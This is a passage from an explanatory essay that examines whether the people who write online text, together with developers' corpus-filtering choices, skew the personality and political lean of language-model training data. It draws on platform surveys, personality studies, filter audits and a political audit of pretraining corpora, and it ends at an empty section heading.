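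Most participants were liberal and had degrees, so the experiment is a poor guide to what keeps conservatives or less educated people quiet. The participants also knew that researchers were reading, and their comments were much longer than the ones they wrote elsewhere on Reddit.

*Inequalities in online discourse*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the experiment, reports that the war between Israel and Hamas in Gaza produced the most toxic comments, followed by gender issues, prostitution and gun control. If hostility does discourage people from commenting, text on these subjects comes from an especially narrow set of authors. People are also likely to check chatbots for bias on these subjects.

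### Who edits Wikipedia

Companies rarely disclose whether they train models on tweets or video transcripts. Wikipedia's use as training data is much better established, and its volunteers are among the most studied writers online.

*Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that more than 600,000 account holders had edited Wikipedia in the previous 30 days, 45 percent of them on the English edition. The site gets more than 15 billion page views a month, or about 25,000 for each of these editors. Most of them make few edits. *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (2024) reports that 35,000 to 40,000 people a month made five or more edits in 2023, down from over 60,000 in April 2007. Writers are thus much rarer on Wikipedia than the 90-9-1 rule suggests, but more common on TikTok, where half of users have posted.

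Other languages show the same pattern. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) examined editing histories from more than 150 language editions and found that a small group of editors dominated each of the four genres it covered. Other people were more likely to undo the most active editors' edits on conspiracy theories and controversial topics, and less likely to undo them on science and cooking. Counting edits may therefore exaggerate how much of the surviving text prolific editors control on the subjects where their opinions would matter most.

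Some of Wikipedia's most prolific contributors are programs. Bots make nearly 40 percent of edits, according to Seets and colleagues, mostly on chores such as fixing links and updating statistics. One bot, built by the linguist Sverker Johansson, writes whole articles in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. Cebuano Wikipedia has few active editors, but it had 6.1 million articles in January 2025, twice as many as the German one. A program may have written most of the Cebuano that models learn from Wikipedia.

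Most of Wikipedia's human editors are men. According to Wiki Education, 80 percent of editors in a 2024 survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, identified as men, 14 percent as women and 5 percent as gender diverse. (People could choose more than one answer.) Women's share has hardly changed since 2008, despite a great deal of effort to raise it. It was 13 percent in a 2008 survey of 43,793 contributors, described in the article *Wikipedia community*, and 15 percent in the foundation's 2021 report, according to Wiki Education's *Changing the face of Wikipedia* (2021).

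Women who edit Wikipedia may be less likely than men to answer these surveys. Bayer (2024), in *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users*, recommends a 2012 reanalysis that corrected for this and estimated that women made up 22.7 percent of American editors in 2008. Researchers have since tried other methods, including a nationally representative survey of American adults. Their estimates varied, but *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, concludes that none overturned the finding that most editors are men.

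Men are also about two thirds of Wikipedia's readers on any given day, according to research that Bayer summarises. With the 2024 figures, this implies that a male reader is nearly three times as likely as a female reader to be an editor. The gender skew on Wikipedia therefore grows considerably between reading and editing, whereas the difference in party on Twitter arose almost entirely when people joined.

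**Age, education and country.** The evidence here is older and more limited. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2018 survey in which most contributors were university graduates and at least 30 years old. In the 2008 survey, 45 percent of contributors had completed only primary or secondary education, but many respondents were teenagers too young to have gone further. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* also reports that nearly three quarters of contributors are in five English-speaking countries. That seems unlikely for Wikipedia as a whole, since more than half of active editors work on editions in languages other than English.

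The 2024 survey found that 3 percent of editors in the United States were black and 3.2 percent Hispanic, compared with 14.2 and 19.5 percent of the country's population. The Wikimedia Foundation invited editors to its next survey on 16 April 2026, according to the project page for *Community Insights 2026*.

Editors' politics are much less certain than their sex. In the raw results of a 2023 survey that mixed readers with contributors, Bayer found that more people placed themselves left of centre than right of it, but a substantial group chose the most right-wing position on the scale. Bayer says this could be an anomaly in the data. About 100,000 people started the 200-question survey and only about 10,600 finished it, so the respondents were unusually patient.

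*Can we cite Wikipedia?* also mentions a study that found less editing in American counties with strong religious practice. This does not show that religious people edit less than their neighbours, because religious counties may also differ in wealth, education or internet access.

Even a well-measured skew among editors may not appear in the articles. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should summarise the views in reliable published sources in proportion to their prominence there. If editors follow the policy, an article's slant depends more on the journalists and academics who wrote the sources than on the volunteer who summarised them. But editors still decide which subjects deserve an article, and they argue over which sources are reliable. Johnson and colleagues also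 cite research that found bias on American political topics declined steadily over the English edition's first ten years, as editors added articles and filled gaps.

### Who uses Reddit

Reddit's discussions can serve as training text, and developers have also used its links to choose web pages to train on, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Less is known about Reddit's users than about Wikipedia's editors.

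Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, analysed the American National Election Studies, which survey random samples of US citizens around each presidential election. In both 2020 and 2024, Reddit's users were disproportionately male and, along with Twitter's, the most educated of any major platform's. They also leaned Democratic, though less so in 2024. The surveys asked whether people used Reddit but not how often they posted, so these findings are a better description of its users as a whole than of the people who write its posts.

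Its writers are probably a small part of that audience in other countries too. The Samara Centre's *2025 Federal Election Report 1* (2025) found that power users dominated discussion on r/Canada, the largest Canadian forum on Reddit, shortly before the 2025 federal election was called.

### How the people who post have changed

Between 2020 and 2024, Republicans overtook Democrats in posting about politics on Twitter. Törnberg weighted survey respondents by how often they said they posted about politics. On this measure, Democratic voters led Republican voters by about 45 points in 2020. By 2024, after Elon Musk had bought the site and renamed it X, Republican voters had a modest lead, a swing of about 50 points. The users as a whole changed much less and still leaned slightly Democratic. Democrats kept visiting the site but posted far less often.

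The large Democratic lead in 2020 seems to conflict with Wojcik and Hughes's earlier finding that heavy and light tweeters were equally Democratic. The most likely reason is that they counted tweets on any subject, while Törnberg counted political posts. Political posts matter more to what a model learns about politics, but Törnberg's measure is cruder because it relies on people's memory and counts everyone who posts several times a day as making 20 posts a month. A few extremely prolific people could move the real balance in either direction.

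Törnberg also found that people who liked their own party and disliked the other posted about politics the most, on both Facebook and X. People with mixed feelings posted the least. Political text from these sites therefore over-represents committed partisans of both parties and under-represents people in the middle. This differs from the distortion that the argument about writers predicts, because it does not make the writers more alike.

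Many Democrats seem to have moved to smaller networks such as Bluesky. *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (2026) scored the language of posts around the 2024 election and found that Bluesky leaned left and Truth Social, Donald Trump's network, leaned right. But the political lean of a text doesn't always match its author's. Over the summer, Bluesky posts that mentioned Joe Biden scored as neutral or slightly right-leaning, quite possibly because left-leaning users were criticising him before he withdrew from the race.

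A swing of 50 points in four years is hard to attribute to openness, because adults' personalities change slowly. Open people may have been more likely to post throughout, but a change of ownership and the departure of one party's supporters evidently changed the site's politics far more. A link between openness and writing could therefore stay the same while the politics of the text reversed.

For a corpus that covers many years, the dates matter as much as the choice of sites. Suppose a site produced the same amount of political text each year, with Democrats leading by 45 points for eight years and Republicans then leading by 5 points for two. Democrats would lead by 35 points over the ten years, even though the people now posting lean Republican. A developer who collected only the last two years would get a Republican-leaning corpus. The real balance would also depend on how many departing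 users deleted their old posts and whether the site still let anyone copy new ones.

Slang, names and events indicate when a text was written, so a model trained on all ten years would draw on a different set of authors for a prompt that reads like a post from 2024 than for one that reads like 2019. Its output need not match the ten-year average.

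## Personality and opinions of people who write

Post counts cannot show whether prolific writers are unusually curious, because websites don't test their users' personalities. Psychologists have studied this by giving the same questionnaire to people who write and people who don't. They most often studied bloggers, when blogging was new.

### Bloggers

The best-known comparison of people who blog with people who don't is *Who Blogs?*, which Guadagno, Okdie and Eno published in 2008. Across two studies, they questioned over 300 American students, about 20 percent of whom kept a blog, mostly about their own lives (Jarrett, 2008, *Dear World*). Students who were more open to new experiences were more likely to blog. High neuroticism was also associated with blogging among women, but not among men.

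A single comparison of all the students, about 60 bloggers and 240 others, would have needed a difference of at least 0.28 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two studies were each smaller than that, so they needed larger differences. Openness therefore probably had a noticeable effect in these samples. But small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because overestimates reach significance more easily than accurate estimates do.

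Students are also an unrepresentative sample of writers. A blogger who discussed the research in *What kind of personality predisposes one to start blogging?* (2008) thought that surveying people at a bloggers' conference, mostly over 30 and writing about technology or politics, would probably give different results.

According to *We've got something for everyone* (Fullwood, Nicholls and Makichi, 2014), Guadagno and colleagues themselves suggested that open people may simply be quicker to try new technology, in which case the link between openness and blogging would fade as blogging became ordinary. Their follow-up, *Who Blogs in 2010?* (Okdie, Guadagno and colleagues, 2011), gives some reason to reject that explanation. Blogging was no longer new, yet openness still predicted it better than any other personality trait did. People who were self-conscious, or who felt that more of their "true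 self" came out online, were also more likely to blog.

*What About Blog?* (Rollings, 2011), a dissertation at the University of Texas at Arlington, compared 231 bloggers with 248 non-bloggers and found the bloggers significantly more open. To be significant with groups of this size, the difference must have been at least about 0.18 standard deviations. Rollings used the older Big Five inventory, so part of the difference could come from bloggers being more inclined to agree with statements.

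Three comparisons thus found results in the same direction, though two of them share authors. They mostly concern people who kept online diaries. Fullwood and colleagues cite earlier research that classed about 70 percent of blogs as personal journals, with the rest commenting on events or sharing knowledge. Their own survey of 160 bloggers found that openness was associated with using a blog as a creative outlet. They also describe an analysis of blog language in which more open bloggers wrote more about leisure, including the arts. A model could train on a lot of this writing and learn little from it about tax or immigration.

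### A Wikipedia study that contradicts itself

The main evidence against the premise seems to come from Wikipedia. In *Personality Characteristics of Wikipedia Members* (2008), Amichai-Hamburger and colleagues compared 69 members with 70 other people in Israel and concluded that the members were lower in openness and agreeableness. *New Scientist* reported that Wikipedians were grumpy and closed-minded, and later researchers have cited the result.

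The study's table shows the opposite for openness. On a scale from 1 to 5, male members averaged 3.75 and male non-members 3.55. Female members averaged 3.92 and female non-members 3.64. Stan Rhodes pointed out the contradiction in a mailing-list post, *a challenge to social media enthusiasm* (2009), and found a likely cause. A sentence in the results starts with a difference in openness but ends with a description of agreeableness. The psychologists may have based their interpretation on this mistake.

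If scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, which is typical of such questionnaires, male members were about a third of a standard deviation more open than non-members, and female members nearly half. These differences would be notable in a larger study, but with only about 70 volunteers in each group, the uncertainty is nearly as large as the differences. The mistake could also be in the table, though that would require matching errors for both sexes. The study supports the premise weakly at most, and it is not good evidence against it.

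The finding on agreeableness has no such problem. Members scored lower than non-members, by 0.16 points among men and 0.44 among women, although all the averages were above the midpoint of the scale. The psychologists attributed this to egocentric motives. However, *Personality traits and knowledge sharing in online communities*, a survey of 256 active Wikipedia users, linked writing articles to a prosocial outlook and to being a trendsetter. The two findings are compatible, since people who enjoy arguing can still be generous with their time.

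*Relationship between personality and attitudes to Wikipedia* (Atroszko, Bereznowski and colleagues) found that Polish students higher in openness thought better of Wikipedia. Low conscientiousness was the trait associated with editing it.

### Posting on social media

Larger studies of social media exist, but many of them measure something other than writing. Bogg (2017), in *Social Media Membership, Browsing, and Profile Updating in a Representative U.S. Sample*, surveyed 992 adults and found that extraversion and neuroticism predicted who joined a social network. Openness did not, although Bogg had expected it to. *One Social Media Company to Rule Them All* also found no significant difference in openness between people who used different combinations of Facebook's platforms. This is not surprising, because nearly two thirds of Bogg's sample belonged to a network, and when most people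 join, members cannot be very different from everyone else.

Sharing is closer to writing. In *How big five personality traits influence information sharing on social media*, Lin, Wang and Sun (2024) combined 27 studies with 31,969 participants and found no clear link with openness. The links with the other traits were tiny. The largest, with agreeableness, was −0.06 on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, so disagreeable people shared slightly more.

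Lin and colleagues' large null result bears only loosely on who writes, because they counted forwarding a message as sharing, and 12 of the 27 studies asked about false messages or fake news, which a curious person might well decline to pass on. A single survey in 20 countries supplied two thirds of the participants. *Opinion Formation on the Internet* summarises a study of 180,000 Facebook users by Bachrach and colleagues, which found that more open people posted more often.

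*Citizens as political participants*, by Bakker (2013), is the most useful study here because it separates people who write about politics online from those who only read. It uses a survey of about 2,000 people representative of the Dutch population. Only 5.8 percent contributed political content at least once a month. Bakker measured openness with one question about curiosity, on a scale from 1 to 7.

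After accounting for age, sex, education, extraversion and interest in politics and news, Bakker found no significant direct effect of curiosity on contributing. But curious people were more interested in politics, talked about it more and read more news online, and people who did these things were more likely to contribute. If curiosity makes people follow politics and following politics makes them post, curious people will write more of the text in a corpus even without a direct effect.

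Each extra point of curiosity raises the logarithm of the odds of contributing by 0.14 directly and 0.13 indirectly, or roughly 0.27 in all. Curiosity had a standard deviation of 1.46 points, so contributors would be about 0.27 × 1.46, or 0.39, standard deviations more curious than other people. A correlation of just under 0.2 between curiosity and the propensity to write, close to the figure assumed in the earlier worked example, would produce this gap. The direct effect is uncertain, and without it the gap would be only 0.19. The same calculation for extraversion gives 0.53, so political writers on these sites seem to differ from the public more in how outgoing they are than in how curious they are.

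### People who write for a living

Books, journalism and academic papers come mostly from people who write as part of their work. Anni, Vainik and Mõttus (2024), in *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations*, gave a questionnaire to 68,540 Estonians. Of the Big Five personality traits, openness varied most between jobs, and occupation accounted for 7 percent of its variance after adjustment for age and sex. Earlier British studies that they review found the highest openness in creative and research jobs and the lowest among machine operators and people in elementary occupations. The University of Edinburgh's summary of the Estonian research, *Personality traits that typify job roles revealed in study*, includes writers among the creative workers who tend to be open.

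This is better evidence than the blogging studies because the sample is far larger and nearly 20,000 participants also had someone who knew them rate their personality. Those ratings differed between occupations about as much as the self-ratings did, so the pattern cannot come only from artists and writers liking to think of themselves as open.

The 7 percent can also be used to estimate how much occupations differ. Its square root is 0.26, so the standard deviation of occupational averages is about a quarter of the standard deviation among individuals. If the averages follow a bell curve, about six of the 263 occupations are more than 0.53 individual standard deviations above the overall average. If writers are in that group, their average openness is at least half a standard deviation above other people's.

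The remaining 93 percent of the variance is between people in the same job. Within a typical occupation, people vary in openness about 96 percent as much as the whole workforce does. Anni and colleagues found that jobs whose members scored higher on the traits usually linked to good performance tended to be more uniform in those traits, so writers may be somewhat more alike than people in a typical occupation, but they would still be a varied group.

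Interest in the work probably explains much of the difference. Anni and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found a correlation of 0.36 between openness and interest in artistic occupations, a category that includes writing. If the 1 percent of people most interested in such work became writers, they would be nearly one standard deviation more open than average. Talent, money and luck also affect who writes for a living, so the true figure is probably lower. A reasonable range for professional writers is half to one standard deviation.

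### How far openness predicts politics

Sibley, Osborne and Duckitt (2012), in *Personality and Political Orientation*, pooled 73 samples totaling 71,895 people and found a correlation of −0.18 between openness and conservatism. More open people are somewhat more likely to be liberal, but openness accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in political views. The link was stronger in countries with less threatening social conditions.

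The link between openness and political opinion also depends on the issue. Malka, Soto and colleagues (2014), in *Do Needs for Security and Certainty Predict Cultural and Economic Conservatism?*, examined surveys from 51 countries. They measured openness only indirectly, by whether people valued conformity, security and tradition more than independence and stimulation, which is close to its opposite. People who did were reliably more conservative on cultural questions such as abortion and homosexuality, but often further left on economic ones. A corpus written by unusually open people should therefore be more liberal than the public about religion and sex, with no dependable lean on taxes or state ownership.

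Even the figure of 0.18 may be partly circular. Some openness questionnaires include statements about values, and one widely used version asks people whether they "tend to vote for liberal political candidates", so its scores partly measure liberalism itself. But very short questionnaires, like Bakker's single question, measure openness imprecisely, which makes its correlations look weaker than they are. These errors work in opposite directions, and 0.18 remains a sensible working figure.

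### The politics of journalists and professors

The political skew among American journalists is much larger than any of these personality differences. Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit (2022) surveyed 1,600 of them for *The American Journalist Under Attack*. About 36 percent called themselves Democrats, 3.4 percent Republicans and about half independents. In the same year, Gallup found that Democrats and Republicans each made up 28 percent of the public.

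American professors also lean Democratic. In *Partisan Registration and Contributions of Faculty in Flagship Colleges* (2020), Langbert and Stevens looked up the voter registration of 12,372 professors at leading American institutions and found 8.5 Democrats for every Republican. Among professors who had donated to politicians, those who gave to Democrats outnumbered those who gave to Republicans by 95 to 1. Donors presumably hold stronger views than people who only register, which by itself would make their ratio more lopsided.

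The figures don't show whether these writers hold similar views to one another or only differ from the public on average. If journalists' views were spread as widely as the public's but centred further to the left, lowering the share of Republicans from 28 to 3.4 percent would take a shift of 1.24 standard deviations. That shift would also raise the share of Democrats to about 74 percent, but the survey found only 36 percent.

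Journalists may really be clustered slightly left of centre, or many liberal journalists may call themselves independents because their profession values neutrality. The second explanation seems likely to account for much of the discrepancy, but researchers can't tell how much from party labels. To decide between the explanations, they would need to ask journalists and the public the same detailed policy questions and report the spread of answers.

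People who post online differ in their politics. In Pew's 2018 survey, 39 percent of the most active American tweeters neither were Democrats nor leaned Democratic, and the people who post most about politics tend to be committed partisans from both parties. The premise that writers hold similar views is therefore wrong for social media. It has support for two professions in one country, though that evidence is more about party than opinion.

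### Why professional writers lean the same way

Personality can account for only a small part of the journalists' lean. If their views were spread as widely as the public's, a ratio of 11 to 1 would correspond to a shift of about 0.97 standard deviations. A difference of one standard deviation in openness shifts views by 0.18 standard deviations. Pew reported in 2024 that voters with a degree favoured the Democrats over the Republicans by 55 percent to 42, and voters in urban counties by 60 to 37. The table converts these figures to shifts on the same scale.

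| Possible cause | Shift to the left, in standard deviations | Share of the journalists' gap |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists are half a standard deviation more open | 0.09 | 9% |
| Journalists are one standard deviation more open | 0.18 | 19% |
| All journalists have degrees | 0.17 | 17% |
| All journalists live in cities | 0.30 | 31% |

The causes overlap, so their shares cannot simply be added together. Open people may be more likely to go to university, and graduates are more likely to live in cities, though many journalists live elsewhere. Even with the highest figure for each cause and no overlap, about a third of the gap would remain unexplained. If the true correlation between openness and politics were 0.3 instead of 0.18, openness would account for 15 to 31 percent of the gap and still not be the main cause.

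The rest probably comes from how professions recruit and keep people. Anni and colleagues describe the psychologist Benjamin Schneider's 1987 theory of attraction–selection–attrition. People apply to organisations whose values resemble their own, organisations hire people who resemble their existing staff, and those who do not fit in tend to leave. These effects don't have to be strong to produce a large imbalance. If each step made a conservative 30 percent less likely than a liberal to get through, an applicant pool with equal numbers would become a workforce with nearly three liberals for every conservative. As the workforce became more liberal, it would become even less attractive to conservatives.

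Editors also shape what gets published, by deciding which articles to commission and which submissions to print. An editor who found arguments from the other side less convincing could narrow the range of published opinion without intending to. But evidence suggests that journalists can keep their politics out of at least some decisions. Hassell, Holbein and Miles (2020), in *There Is No Liberal Media Bias in Which News Stories Political Journalists Choose to Cover*, wrote to journalists across the United States about a fictional candidate who wanted coverage. Most of the journalists they surveyed were liberal, yet those who replied were about as interested in a conservative candidate as in a progressive one. The experiment tested which stories journalists choose, not how they word them, and a slant in wording might be easier to miss.

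Writers also read one another, which could make their views more alike. Selection on openness barely does this. If every writer moved a fifth of the way towards the average view of all writers, the spread of views would fall by 20 percent, but the average would stay the same. Reading one another would therefore not by itself make writers more liberal. It could also spread habits of phrasing and ideas about which questions are worth asking, which surveys of party identification would not measure.

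The political gap is smaller for people who post on social media, and openness could explain more of it. If heavy tweeters differed from the public in openness as much as Bakker's contributors differed in curiosity, about 55 percent of them would be Democrats or lean Democratic, compared with 52 percent of the public. The actual figure was 61 percent, so openness would account for nearly a third of the difference. This estimate is probably too high, because openness only weakly predicts sharing in the research that Lin and colleagues collected.

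Of the two premises, the one about openness holds up better across different kinds of writer, although the effect is modest and the evidence from social media is mixed. Studies find a much bigger difference in political views, but only in particular professions. The history of journalism suggests that personality did not create that difference. When researchers first surveyed American journalists in 1971, about 26 percent were Republicans and 36 percent Democrats, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the public too. By 2022 the share of Democrats had hardly changed, while most of the Republicans had gone. Openness may predict party better now than it did then, because the parties have sorted more clearly into liberal and conservative. But journalism presumably attracted curious people in 1971 as well, when far more journalists were Republicans.

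## What audits of training corpora find

A skew among writers reaches a model only if it survives the steps developers use to turn the web into a corpus, which discard most of the text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a language model with openly published training data, states that the early rounds of filtering cut the model's web text from 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, about 15 percent of the original. Later steps discard more and may repeat some of what remains.

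### Text lost before anyone judges quality

Most corpora begin with Common Crawl, whose software follows links and saves public pages. It does not collect private messages or posts that only logged-in users can see. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ranks Common Crawl's domains by how many well-connected sites link to them. In August 2026, the lowest-ranked 99 percent of domains held 70.5 percent of the pages with a usable amount of text. These domains belonged to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals, including a French roofing contractor and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

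*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million English-language websites that had a page about their creators, and classes three quarters of those creators as organisations. Much of a raw web crawl is closer to a roofing contractor's page than to the essays, articles and posts assumed in the argument about writers. Such a page probably reveals little about its author's temperament or politics.

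Developers next select a language. For Olmo 3, they kept pages that an automatic classifier scored as at least 65 percent likely to be English. This filter also removes some English text. Lucy and colleagues found that such classifiers tend to give low scores to pages from Asia, even among pages on the same topics. One classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with East Asia as one associated with northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others contained names of people, places and products that the classifier misidentified as foreign text. An English corpus therefore over-represents Britain and North America even among people who write in English.

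Developers also apply simple rules, such as minimum lengths and lists of banned words. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of C4, a widely used web corpus, with and without a banned-word list applied. The list removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language, a variety of English that many black Americans speak. The labels are unreliable, since native speakers who checked a sample found that most of the documents, including some lists of rappers' names, had no identifiable features of the variety. Still, 13 of the 16 more recent filters the paper tested also favoured mainstream white American English.

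The political effect of losing this text is not obvious, because a filter that favours socially privileged authors does not necessarily favour liberal ones. Most black Americans vote for Democrats, so a corpus with less of their writing would, if anything, move to the right.

Removing duplicates changes each remaining writer's share of the corpus. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that the developers of FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, looked for near-identical pages within each snapshot of the crawl, but not across snapshots. If fifty local newspapers print the same agency story, most of the copies disappear. But a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus again with each snapshot, which should favour people and institutions that keep their sites running.

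### Which authors the early quality filters preferred

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell random web pages apart from books, Wikipedia articles and pages linked from Reddit. Pages that resembled the second group were more likely to enter the corpus. OpenAI was therefore measuring quality by similarity to sources whose contributors were already an unusual group.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The writers were similar in age and wrote for similar readers, but lived in very different places. Newspapers from larger schools scored higher, as did those from richer, better-educated and more urban areas.

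Each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, a newspaper's average score was about one percentage point higher if local home values were twice as high, or if the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Newspapers in fully urban counties scored 7 points higher than those in fully rural ones. Together, these differences mean that a school newspaper in an urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $400,000 would be expected to score about 11 points higher than one in a rural county where the figures are 20 percent and $100,000. The school and area characteristics explained only 14 percent of the variation between newspapers, and the data describe places, not individual students.

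Subject matter had a larger effect. An opinion article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. The filter would therefore have increased the share of political commentary in the corpus and the influence of the people who write it. Newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, although this comparison did not account for wealth, education or how urban the counties were. The filter did not select for accuracy, since articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores.

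Lucy and colleagues used software to extract people's descriptions of themselves from their websites, then ran six quality filters and four language filters on a random page from each site. If developers kept only the tenth of pages that a GPT-3-style filter scored highest, they would retain 38 percent of the pages by self-described correspondents and 34 percent of those by essayists. If they instead removed the lowest-scoring tenth, they would lose 33 percent of home inspectors' pages and 24 percent of estate agents'. Filters trained to recognise quality text also gave slightly higher scores to pages by people in more prestigious occupations.

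Lucy and colleagues' results are good evidence that corpus construction can strengthen a skew towards professional writers. If journalists lean left and home inspectors do not, a filter that keeps more of the journalists' text can shift a corpus to the left even though it doesn't select for political views. But the study tested each filter separately, whereas developers combine them, and a later step can cancel or reinforce the effect of an earlier one.

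The effect on openness is harder to predict. Some of these filters keep more of the pages by essayists and composers, and creative workers tend to be high in openness. But three of the filters removed personal blogs more often than average, and psychologists have studied openness in bloggers more than in other writers. The filters also seem to keep verbal creative work more often than visual work. A set of rules about length, repetition and common words removed 38 percent of illustrators' pages but only 17 percent of psychotherapists', perhaps because illustrators' pages contain pictures and few sentences.

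### What current filters reward

Newer filters often rely on an AI model's ratings of how educational a page is. To make FineWeb-Edu, developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, score sample pages from 0 to 5. They then trained a smaller classifier to imitate those scores and kept the pages it rated 3 or higher. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9 percent.

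The scores partly reflect style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page to sound like Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into the corpus. People who already write that way have the same advantage. Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.03 percent of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009 percent of FineWeb-Edu's, a thirtyfold drop.

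With a filter this strict, even a weak preference matters. By the breeders' formula, keeping the top 9 percent shifts any correlated quantity by about 1.8 standard deviations times the correlation. If quality scores correlated at just 0.1 with left-leaning views, the filter would move the average view 0.18 standard deviations to the left. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, that shift would turn an evenly balanced web into a corpus with about 1.7 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The audits described here do not measure this correlation, so 0.1 is only an illustration.

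Developers usually choose filters that lead to models with high test scores. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of DCLM, another major corpus, chose their classifier because models trained on the filtered text did better on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam on academic subjects. Selecting text this way will favour authors who write like textbooks, whether or not they represent anyone else.

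Developers then add rewritten copies of text they favour. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) explains that Nvidia sorts web pages into quality bands and trains only on the middle band and above. Nvidia had a model from the Chinese company Alibaba rewrite pages from the second-highest band according to five different instructions, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. If favoured authors wrote 10 percent of a corpus and a developer added five rewrites of everything they wrote, each as long as the original, their share would rise to 40 percent, counting the rewrites. However, a rewrite may preserve an author's content better than their tone or opinions.

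Such rewriting is now common on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion tokens of AI-generated training text, of which about 6.5 trillion came from rephrasing web pages. The mix of sources also shifted during training from general web text towards code, mathematics and science. This shift reduces the proportion of text in which people express opinions, but it doesn't necessarily change the balance among those opinions.

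One company's choices about training data can also affect other companies' models. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 percent of which came from data that Nvidia had released. A preference built into Nvidia's filters would therefore appear in both companies' models.

### The politics of the documents

The most detailed audit of political content in training data first appeared in 2025 and was revised in 2026. It covers four pretraining corpora: the Pile, RefinedWeb, and Olmo 3's Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3. It also covers two of Olmo 3's post-training datasets, one of example conversations and one of preferences between answers.

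The researchers drew large random samples from each dataset. The samples for the previous model, Olmo 2, ranged from about 193,000 to 314,000 documents. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labeled each document as left, right or neutral by American standards. If one model labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left or right, the researchers used the left or right label. If one labeled it left and the other right, the researchers used Gemma's label.

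About 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents were political, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, with left-right ratios between 1.66 and 2.55. Only about 2.5 percent of the post-training documents were political, but their ratios were higher, at about 4.5 for the preference data and 6.3 for the conversations. In the Olmo 2 samples, the two pretraining corpora had ratios of 2.8 and 3.1, above the 1.66 to 2.55 range.

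These labels contain many errors. The researchers tested the classifiers on news articles that political experts had labelled. Qwen correctly identified 73 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 51 percent of the left-leaning ones, and it usually labelled the rest neutral. Gemma had nearly the same problem. Combining the two classifiers should catch more of both kinds, but the audit probably still undercounts left-leaning text.

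Neutral documents are a bigger source of uncertainty. They made up 39 percent of the test articles, and Qwen wrongly labelled about a tenth of them as political. In a real corpus, about 95 percent of documents are neutral. The error rate there must be lower, because the classifiers labelled only 5.4 percent of all documents as political. But if they mislabelled just 1 percent of neutral documents, more than a sixth of the supposedly political text would not be political. In the test, the mistaken labels were split about equally between left and right, which would pull a left-to-right ratio towards 1. One of the instructions could bias the labels the other way, because it listed "estate tax" as a left-leaning term, although that is the tax's ordinary legal name.

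The researchers also counted documents from news outlets with a known slant, a check that relied less on the classifiers' choice of side. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80 to 86 percent of the matched documents in the three corpora that recorded web addresses. This is weaker support than it seems, because the list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, the left-leaning share would still have been 79 percent.

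The researchers also measured whether documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. In RefinedWeb, the lean varied with the subject.

| Policy | Documents in support | Documents opposed | Share taking the left-leaning side |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 79% |
| Civil rights and protection of minorities | 2,044 | 641 | 76% |
| Free markets and deregulation | 397 | 1,153 | 74% |
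| Cuts in public spending and debt | 287 | 689 | 71% |
| A larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 68% |
| International cooperation and trade | 475 | 307 | 61% |
| Stronger policing and criminal justice | 705 | 919 | 57% |
| Tighter limits on immigration | 234 | 280 | 54% |

In RefinedWeb, the lean on markets, spending and welfare is about as strong as the lean on civil rights, and much stronger than the lean on immigration. This pattern is hard to explain mainly by openness, which has no dependable link with economic views. Professional writers' politics could explain it better, and so could the tendency of critics to write more than people who are content. The stance labels are imperfect, since the classifier was right about three quarters of the time when it detected support or opposition.

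All four corpora leaned the same way on every issue, and their stances had an average pairwise correlation of 0.96. The Pile and RefinedWeb correlated at 0.997, even though RefinedWeb comes entirely from Common Crawl and only 3 percent of the Pile documents that Deas and colleagues examined do. A single company's filter is therefore unlikely to have created the lean. The strength of the lean varied between corpora on some issues, including economic policy, and different filtering may be one reason.

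Premise 4 is that building a corpus keeps or strengthens the skew. The political audit found the lean in every finished corpus, which supports the claim that the skew is kept. The researchers did not compare the same web pages before and after filtering, so the audit cannot establish that the skew gets stronger. They also labelled documents rather than authors, and a conservative freelancer may have written a left-leaning article for a liberal magazine.

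### Why a correlation of 0.88 does not show cause

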